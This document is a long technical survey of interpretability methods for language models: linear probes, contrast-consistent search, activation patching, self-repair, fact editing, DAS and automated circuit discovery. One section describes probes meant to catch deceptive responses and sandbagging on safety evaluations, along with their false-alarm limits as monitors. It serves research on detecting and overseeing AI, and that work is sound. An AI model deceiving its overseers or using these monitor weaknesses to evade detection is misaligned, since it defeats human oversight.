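| Dataset | Spelling alone | Probe | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
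| US places | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Art and entertainment | 0.16 | 0.89 | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 54% |

The world and US results hold up well, though they are weaker than the raw scores implied. Gurnee and Tegmark had also suggested that large enough models could form detailed maps of single cities, but their New York result does not hold up, because borough names and street numbers explain the score about as well as such a map would.

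Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could score well on world places even if the model has no map and only represents which country each place is in. The probe could multiply each country feature by that country's average latitude and add up the results, so the geography would come from the probe's training labels. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the training data. Their error measure was the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself, with 0.5 for guessing. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to place unseen countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. For New York, leaving out a borough raised the error to 0.433, close to guessing. The error for dates rose much less, from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures.

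Evidence that the models use these representations is weaker. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron whose activation tracked the release dates of artworks. Setting the activation to different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, book and film. This shows that one neuron affects the predicted dates in a few prompts, but not that the model reasons with a timeline.

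The worry about country features applies to other geometric findings too. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied two-digit addition and multiplication in three models, where earlier work had found numbers arranged on a helix. They examined each combination of model, layer, arithmetic concept and preprocessing method separately. With unprocessed activations, the concept was decodable in 89% of the combinations. They then removed related concepts from the activations. In 81% of 1,330 cases, this did not strengthen the evidence for the shape, so they attributed the shape to the related concepts.

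Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests, which covered decodability, shape, whether the shape was the concept's own or inherited from another concept, and effect on the output. The criterion is strict because some concepts are by definition functions of others. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers multiplied, so its shape should count as inherited. Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the others. The low count is therefore a reason not to name a representation after the concept a researcher happened to probe for, but it is not evidence that the representations are unused.

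### Finding truth without labels

A probe for truth would be most valuable for statements that people can't check, but those are exactly the ones for which nobody has labels. In 2022 Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs none. It uses contrast pairs, such as "The capital of France is Paris. This statement is true" and the same text ending in "false". The researcher records the activation for each version and subtracts the average for all texts with that ending, so that the words "true" and "false" themselves no longer separate the two groups. A probe $p$ then assigns each version a probability of being correct, and training minimises

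$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The squared-difference term in the loss for Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) is zero when the probabilities for a statement and its denial add up to one, as they should. The minimum term discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, CCS was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly.

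Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in 2023 that nothing in this formula is specific to truth. For any yes-or-no property of the original statement, such as whether it mentions a banana, a probe achieves exactly zero loss if it outputs 1 for $x^+$ and 0 for $x^-$ when the statement has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Which property CCS finds therefore depends on what stands out in the activations. When the researchers appended a random word to each text, CCS could learn to distinguish the words instead of the right answers, and when they added a character's opinion, it could learn to predict that opinion. Levinstein and Herrmann, also in 2023, found that CCS and a supervised truth probe failed to generalise reliably to simple negations.

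Contrast pairs have been more useful for tasks where the prompt makes the desired judgement prominent. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two texts was better and took the difference between the activations for the answers "1" and "2". Their unsupervised probe was the direction in which these differences varied most. It agreed with human judgements more often than the models' own answers did, for every model tested except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. On a dataset with adversarial examples, both the probes and the prompted answers became less accurate, but the probes' accuracy fell less. Farquhar and colleagues' objection still applies, because Maiya, Liu and colleagues needed human labels to know that they had found the right direction.

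### Truth directions and the word "not"

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark built a supervised probe using simple true and false statements. They took the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements as the probe's direction, then tested whether it also worked on other topics. Garg later trained text-only classifiers on the same data. These did little better than chance on most of the datasets, but they scored 97% to 99% on number comparisons because the wording of the numbers reveals the answer. A probe's success within the number-comparison datasets is therefore weak evidence for a truth direction.

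Transfer to a different dataset is a better test. The table shows accuracy for Garg's text-only classifiers and for Marks and Tegmark's probes on two Llama 2 models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training statements | Test statements | Text only (%) | Probe, 13B (%) | Probe, 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | The same with "not" | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |
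| Locations of cities, with and without "not" | Negated Spanish–English translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |

Probes trained on one type of statement can fail badly on its opposite, and a score of 7% means that the probe has the labels almost exactly reversed. Probes trained on both types transfer very well, even to a new topic. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in 2024. They found that the activation for a statement is roughly

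$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, g + \tau q\, v$$

where $\tau$ is $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false statements, and $q$ is $+1$ for affirmative and $-1$ for negated ones. The direction $g$ encodes truth in general, while $v$ changes sign under negation. A difference of means computed from affirmative statements alone points along $g + v$. On negated statements, truth lies along $g - v$, and the dot product of the two is $|g|^2 - |v|^2$. If $v$ is longer than $g$, the probe gets most negated statements wrong, as happened in the 70B model. Training on equal numbers of both kinds cancels $v$ and leaves only $g$.

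This explains the early failures, and including negations in the training data is a practical remedy. A direction that carries over from numbers to Spanish vocabulary can hardly depend on the wording of one topic. But all these statements are short, and the true ones also agree with most written sources. The results therefore can't separate truth from agreement with common knowledge, and they are little evidence of how such a probe would behave on a widespread misconception or an unsettled question.

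### Probes for harmful requests

Probes are attractive as detectors because they add almost no computation. The model has already computed the activations, so a linear probe on Llama 2 70B adds about 8,000 multiplications per token to the model's roughly 70 billion. Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposes using probes as a first layer of monitoring, followed by methods that need more compute.

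A probe can learn the style of its training examples instead of the property it is meant to detect. *False Sense of Security*, a 2025 study of probes for malicious inputs, reports near-perfect accuracy on data similar to the training set and large drops on other data. Simple classifiers based on word sequences did about as well as the probes. Further experiments suggested that the probes were detecting trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, not harmfulness.

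Garg found the same weakness in probes that Chen and colleagues published in 2024 to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2's activations. Those probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier that used only the words of the conversation scored 92% to 98%. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text contained clues to that attribute by design. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones from Llama 2, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. It had evidently learned some of the style of the model that wrote its training data. The original probes may still detect something beyond what the text classifier uses, but this dataset can't show that they do.

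Probes used in production must also handle long texts. If a probe scores every token and a harmful passage takes up 50 tokens of a 10,000-token document, averaging the scores gives that passage a weight of only 0.5%. Taking the maximum score avoids this dilution but increases false alarms. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, a 100-token message triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 100,000-token document 63% of the time. An attention probe instead learns how much weight to give each token, and Google DeepMind's team reports that such probes are particularly effective on long texts.

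In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes for detecting misuse of its Gemini models. Existing designs generalised poorly from short inputs to long ones. New ways of combining the probes' scores for individual tokens helped, but the probes also needed training data from varied sources. Using the probe for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to a language model gave the best balance of cost and accuracy.

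Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement the same month in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a system for blocking attempts to extract dangerous information. A lightweight first stage screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as Anthropic's baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of production requests. These figures are for whole systems, so they don't show how well a probe would do alone.

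### Detecting deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built a deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B in 2025. They trained it on simple examples, including pairs of responses in which the model was told to be honest or dishonest. They tested it on more realistic scenarios, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The AUC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

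For a monitor, the false-alarm rate matters more than the AUC. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million responses, a probe with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and flag about 10,000 honest ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate on ordinary chat may also make the probe look better than it is, because a probe that merely reacted to talk of lying would rarely fire there. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

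Performance also depends on the kind of lie. Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released a larger collection of more than 70,000 lies and honest responses from four models. The detection methods they tested, including a probe, systematically missed some kinds of lies. These methods did especially badly when the transcript alone didn't reveal whether the model had lied.

Deceptive responses are harder to label than dangerous requests. People can usually tell whether a request asks for a dangerous recipe by reading it, but a false answer isn't necessarily deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argued in 2025 that researchers lack the clearly labelled examples needed to evaluate a deception detector. To call a response deceptive, researchers have to establish that the model represents the claim as false and is trying to make someone believe it. A model that gives a wrong answer may have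 made a mistake, and one that lies under instructions may be playing a role.

Researchers can create clearer cases of deception by telling a model to lie or training it to keep a secret, but a probe might then learn to detect the instruction or the effect of the training. The detection rate of 95% to 99% applies to the scenarios Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues constructed. No comparable figure exists for deception that arises without prompting, because nobody has a reliably labelled set of such cases.

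## Activation patching: changing internal states to test causes

Erasing a property from an activation, as in amnesic probing, can produce an activation unlike any the model computes on real text. Activation patching reduces this problem by replacing the activation with one from another run of the same model.

### One experiment on the IOI prompt

The experiment uses two prompts. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", which changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". Both have 14 tokens, so their positions line up.

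1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as one attention head's output at the final "to", with the saved clean one. Later layers compute from there as usual.

The logit difference is "Mary" minus "John" in all three runs. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that it is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −1.4 in the patched run. The normalised logit difference is

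$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{-1.4 + 3.5}{3.5 + 3.5} = 0.3$$

The patch has moved the output 30% of the way back to the clean answer. Researchers repeat this for every component they want to test. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest starting with the whole residual stream and then moving to single heads. With the 12 layers and 14 positions here, the first step takes 168 patched runs and the second takes 2,016. Fast approximations exist for large models.

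Patching finds only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Both prompts call for a name, so patching can't find components that only predict that a name comes next. The corrupted prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" also makes "John" the right answer, but the answer is still the second name. Patching with that prompt would miss a head that encodes only whether the answer is the first or second name.

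Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probabilities because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. However, a patch that only damages the model may pull the logits for both names towards the same value. In this example, that would move the difference from −3.5 towards zero and look like partial restoration. Checking whether the logit for "Mary" has risen helps rule this out.

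### Restoring and damaging

The experiment above copies clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores the answer. Researchers can also copy corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks it. Restoring, or denoising, tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring back the behaviour, and damaging, or noising, tests whether it is necessary. The two can give different answers. Suppose the output depends on component C, which reads from A and B:

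| How C works | Restoring A alone | Damaging A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Breaks the behaviour |
| C needs either A or B (OR) | Restores the behaviour | No effect, because B still works |

For the AND case, Heimersheim and Nanda invent a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the two words together raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head alone has no effect, because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace", but damaging the head breaks the completion. An example of the OR case would be two heads that each copy the right name to the last position, where either one is enough.

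The AND case shows that an unchanged output doesn't necessarily mean the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these techniques to non-experts, interprets it that way. It is also easy to read too much into a successful restoration. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but this doesn't show that the neuron produces that output by itself, because its clean activation already reflects the head's contribution.

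### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation also damages a clean run, but the replacement value doesn't have to come from a matched prompt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one coordinate of a head's output is 5 when the answer is the first name and 3 when it is the second. Only the difference between 5 and 3 gives later layers information about the order. Zero ablation sets the value to 0, which removes that difference but also removes a constant that later layers may depend on. Mean ablation sets it to 4, which removes only the variation. Resample ablation uses the value from another prompt, so the replacement is at least one the model has computed on real text.

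A single resampled value can be unrepresentative, so researchers average over several. Resampling from an unrelated prompt replaces everything specific to the original, whereas using a matched prompt changes only the property under study. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend matched prompts in most situations, partly because they tend to keep activations closer to their normal range.

### Path patching

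Patching a head changes the input of every later component that reads from it. Path patching changes the input of just one. The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can swap head A's contribution only in the copy that component B reads:

$$h_B' = h_B - o_A^{\text{clean}} + o_A^{\text{corrupted}}$$

The components between A and B keep their clean outputs, so the change reaches B only by the direct route. B's new output then feeds into the rest of the model.

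Path patching can distinguish two arrangements of components A and B that look the same when researchers patch whole components. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads from A and strengthens or partly cancels its effect. Patching only the direct path from A to the output changes the output only in the second arrangement. However, this method requires a larger search, since GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

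### Self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of ablating attention layers on factual prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On most prompts and at most layers, ablation lowered the correct token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect on that logit. The drop should have been at least as large as the direct effect, because an attention layer can also supply information to later layers.

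This happened because later layers changed their behaviour. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the right answer, and MLP layers that had been suppressing that answer suppressed it less. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for such redundancy.

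Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

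The Hydra paper found that later components compensate for about 70% of the effect lost to ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring, because an important component should still be visible through the remaining 30%. But Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of compensation varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, and the model did better without the head. So researchers can't correct an ablation score by assuming 70% compensation.

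Part of the effect doesn't come from another component taking over. Before the unembedding, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. A head that supports the right answer often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which scales up everything that is left:

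$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, if a logit is 15, a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to zero, and $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% rescaling therefore hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for 30% of self-repair. The rescaling also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation always shrank the divisor, mean ablation did so on 99% of tokens, and resample ablation on 91%.

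A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head does little on normal input. Comparing the drop with the head's direct effect, or ablating the suspected backups along with the head, can reveal the compensation.

### Locating a fact and editing it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a variant of patching called causal tracing to find where a model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the run by adding random noise to the embeddings, then restored clean activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. The method is sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a later finding that the model can still recall the fact with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

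Meng and colleagues also developed an editing method, ROME, which changes the output matrix of one MLP layer:

$$W_{\text{out}}' = W_{\text{out}} + a\,b^{\top}$$

ROME sets $a$ and $b$ so that the layer's usual activation for "Eiffel Tower" produces a vector that makes the model answer "Rome". If causal tracing finds where the model stores a fact, the edit should work best there. But in 2023 Hase and colleagues found that ROME also works in layers where causal tracing suggests the fact is not stored.

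The formula suggests why. For an activation $x$, the edit adds $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to the layer's output, whatever the layer did before, so it can introduce a new answer strong enough to outweigh the old one without changing the part of the model that produced the old one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) makes this argument more precise by showing that such edits are approximately equivalent to interventions on a single direction of the layer's activation. A successful edit shows that editing a layer can change the answer, but not that the model normally retrieves the fact there.

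### Patching one direction

Copying a whole activation moves many features at once. To move only one, a researcher can patch along a direction $v$ of length one and leave everything perpendicular to it alone:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Here $h'$ comes from the other prompt. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the direction from data. The researcher first writes an algorithm that the model might be using, with a variable such as whether the answer is the first or second name. For each pair of prompts, the algorithm gives the output expected if this variable took its value from the other prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts $v$ so that the patched model gives that output as often as possible. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which it does so. With more than one direction,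 DAS learns a rotation of the activation and swaps some of the rotated coordinates.

Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can pass such a test without carrying the signal in normal runs. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units have values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Suppose the network is run on 1 and the activation for 5 is patched in along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The direction appears to carry the input, but the patch works by using a difference in the first unit, which does not affect the output, to change the second, which is always zero in normal runs.

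MLP layers have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position of the answer in IOI prompts, once in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and once in the residual stream after it. The table shows how much patching reduced the logit difference. At 100% the model has no preference between the names, and above that it prefers the wrong one.

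| What they patched | MLP activation | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "unread" means unread by the three heads that copy the name. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model, although patching one direction within it had a large effect. Researchers could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual stream is less prone to this problem because every update at that position passes through it.

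Several developers of DAS rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out that the MLP direction changed the model's prediction on only about 4% of prompts, compared with 70% for a direction in the residual stream. They would have read 4% as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage reduction can look large when almost nothing has changed. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves. The warning is fair, but the average logit difference on these prompts is about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction is roughly 1.6 logits, and three such components would be enough to flip the answer.

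They also argue that removing the unread part is a bad test because it rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the third unit clearly carries the input. Removing its unread part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But this result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining vector to length one, which brings the output back to 5. The suspicious direction $(1, 1, 0)$ also passes the rescaled test, so this network is too small to show whether the test works.

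Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on factual recall, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. The direction may therefore do nothing more general than produce that one answer. Both groups agree that the MLP layer contributes little to the IOI task, but they disagree about whether careful use of DAS would have revealed this anyway. Patching the whole component is an additional check that takes little extra compute. If a direction has a large effect but the component containing it has none, the difference needs an explanation.

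### What an unrestricted map can match

DAS assumes that a variable corresponds to a linear subspace. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* by replacing the rotation with an invertible neural network $\phi$. They applied $\phi$ to the activation, replaced some of the resulting coordinates with those from another prompt, and mapped the result back with $\phi^{-1}$.

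They proved that under fairly weak assumptions, some map of this kind can perfectly match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The proof relies mainly on two of the assumptions. The first is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so a powerful enough map, like an unlimited probe, can compute any variable the algorithm uses. The second is that every output can be reached from some activation at each layer, so the map can choose one that produces the output the algorithm requires.

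The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments also covered networks that cannot. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on IOI, using an algorithm that checks which name is repeated and outputs the other. Their nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on randomly initialised models, so a perfect score from such a map is no evidence that the model uses the algorithm. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy over training roughly followed the model's own accuracy on the task.

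The nonlinear map's accuracy was low when the training and test prompts had no names in common, which exposed the problem. Random models are a useful second control, as they are for probes. Restricting the map to linear functions also seems reasonable for now, because *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a nonlinear representation of a causal variable. That may partly be because most researchers have searched with linear methods.

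### Moving a state to another prompt

Ablating a head can harm a task, a probe can read the task from the head's activation, and restoring the activation can repair the harm. Even together, these results don't establish that the head specifies which operation the model performs. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this by moving the activation to a prompt for a different operation. If the activation specifies addition, moving it to a subtraction prompt should push the model towards addition.

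The study tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke zeroed heads one at a time to find those that mattered more for one kind of task than for the others. To test for repair, he zeroed a head at every position, then restored its original activation only at the prompt positions. The table shows four of the heads. The last column is the change in the log-probability of the source prompt's answer after the transfer.

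| Model and task | Layer and head (from 0) | Damage repaired | Effect of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0, 0 | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, digit properties | 0, 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6, 4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25, 12 | 102% | +0.001 |

Only the Qwen head had a substantial effect. In a control, moving its activation between two prompts that asked for the same operation raised the source answer's log-probability even more, by 1.338, so the transfer evidently carried general information about the source prompt. This is not very surprising, because the head is in the first layer and can only combine the embeddings of the prompt's tokens.

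Other controls used source prompts with the same answer but a different operation, or random changes of the same size. Quirke also patched prompts with their own activations to check that the procedure did no harm. No head or set of heads tested transferred an operation cleanly.

The AND case offers one explanation. If several components must all signal the same operation, disrupting any one of them can break the behavior and restoring it can repair it, but changing one alone can't switch the operation. Another possible explanation is that the rest of the model can still use the target prompt's own instruction. Patching sets of five heads didn't produce a clean transfer either, but the operation could depend on more heads, or on MLPs.

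Quirke checked whether the method could detect a transferable state at all. In Qwen, adding a vector known to encode a task raised success on an underspecified prompt from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite, as it did in the tests of the heads. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention overrode the instruction. It succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. But this worked in only one of three training runs, and the intervention changed the residual stream rather than a head's output.

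The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per task and fixed templates. The transfer results for heads also lack complete confidence intervals. Because no positive control matched the conditions of the main test, Quirke doesn't treat the failed transfers as proof that these models lack a transferable representation of the operation.

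## Circuit discovery algorithms and faithfulness scores

Experiments on single heads can miss an operation that depends on several components at once. Researchers therefore also search for circuits, which are groups of components and the connections between them, and test each circuit by ablating everything else.

### Choosing edges one at a time

Researchers first describe the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, plus one node each for the embeddings and logits. The residual stream adds up all earlier outputs, so each node has an edge to every later node. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Llama 3.2 1B has 386,713.

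To run a circuit, researchers give the model a clean prompt but send corrupted activations along every edge outside the circuit. Node $v$ then receives

$$\sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z_u' \,\big]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if not. The output of $u$ is $z_u$ in the current run and $z_u'$ on the corrupted prompt. This is path patching on thousands of edges at once.

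Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Visit the nodes in order, from the logits back to the embeddings.
3. At each node, corrupt one incoming edge and measure how much further the output moves from the full model's. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
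4. If the increase is below $\tau$, leave that edge corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it. Then test the next edge.

One test case was the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. But the results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and, in one case, on the order in which ACDC tested the edges. The order matters whenever either of two heads is enough for the task, because ACDC discards the one it tests first and then keeps the other.

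### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests, which is expensive even for GPT-2 small. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated all the effects together with a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). If $m(x)$ is the logit difference on the clean prompt $x$, corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes it by approximately

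$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z_u' - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v\, m(x)$$

where $\nabla_v\, m(x)$ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the input of $v$. One forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every $z_u'$, one on the clean prompt gives every $z_u$, and one backward pass gives every gradient. EAP therefore takes three passes where direct patching takes tens of thousands. Researchers average the scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute values.

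EAP's scores are rough estimates. In a small model that completes Python docstrings, they explained only 27% of the variance in the effects measured by direct patching. EAP still matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. On the docstring task, running ACDC on the edges EAP kept worked better than EAP alone.

A linear estimate is zero wherever the gradient is zero, even if corrupting the edge changes the output. Suppose the logit difference depends on an activation $z$ as $\min(z, 1)$, and $z$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the edge lowers the logit difference by 1, but the slope at $z = 3$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. With KL divergence as the metric, this happens to every edge, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been corrupted and all its gradients are zero there.

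Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this by averaging the gradient over inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Their method is EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z_u' - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_v\, m\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, and $K = 5$ steps are enough in practice. In the example above, if $z$ grows in proportion to the step, the five gradients are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.2, so the score is $-3 \times 0.2 = -0.6$. This is much closer to the true value of $-1$. The method needs about five times as much computation as EAP, however many edges the model has.

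On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's, although direct patching sometimes did better than both. Hanna and colleagues also found that a large overlap with a hand-found circuit does not guarantee that a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, because one missing edge can cut the only route to the output.

Both methods usually add up an edge's scores over all token positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out that this lets a large positive score at one position cancel a large negative one at another. When they ranked edges for IOI in a way that prevents cancellation, 17.1% of the top 1% of edges changed, compared with 3.9% between different subsets of the data. Their version of EAP scores each position separately and, on the greater-than task, reached similar faithfulness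 with far fewer edges.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The standard score for a circuit $C$ in a model $G$ is its faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every edge is corrupted. This is the normalised logit difference from activation patching, applied to a whole circuit instead of a single patch.

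The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Some components lower the right answer's logit, as a few heads in GPT-2 small do on IOI. A circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model and score above 1. A circuit scores below 0 if it favours the wrong answer more than the empty circuit does. The ratio also becomes unstable when the corrupted prompt barely changes the model's performance, because the denominator is then close to zero.

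*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives three examples from multiple-choice questions about marketing, using Llama 3.2 1B. It measures performance as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

| Question | Model, clean prompt | Model, corrupted prompt | Circuit | Faithfulness | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
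| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

For question 2, the circuit does worse than the model but has a faithfulness above 1. Corrupting the prompt happened to improve the model's performance, so the numerator and denominator are both negative. The last column shows the alternative that Wu and Barez propose, which penalises deviations in either direction and never goes below 0:

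$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(G) - m(C)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}\right|,\, 1\right)$$

A faithful circuit can leave out components that the model uses. If two heads each copy the right name and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful. When Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in 2022, they added two more criteria. A circuit is complete if it still behaves like the full model after researchers remove any subset of the circuit's components from both. The circuit with one copying head is incomplete because removing that head breaks the circuit but doesn't change the model's answer. A circuit is minimal if removing any one component substantially changes the circuit's performance, either on its own or after some set of the other components has been removed. A minimal circuit can therefore include both copying heads, since each matters when the other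 is missing. Checking every subset is feasible only for the smallest circuits, so researchers usually report only faithfulness.

### Where the methods stand on a common benchmark

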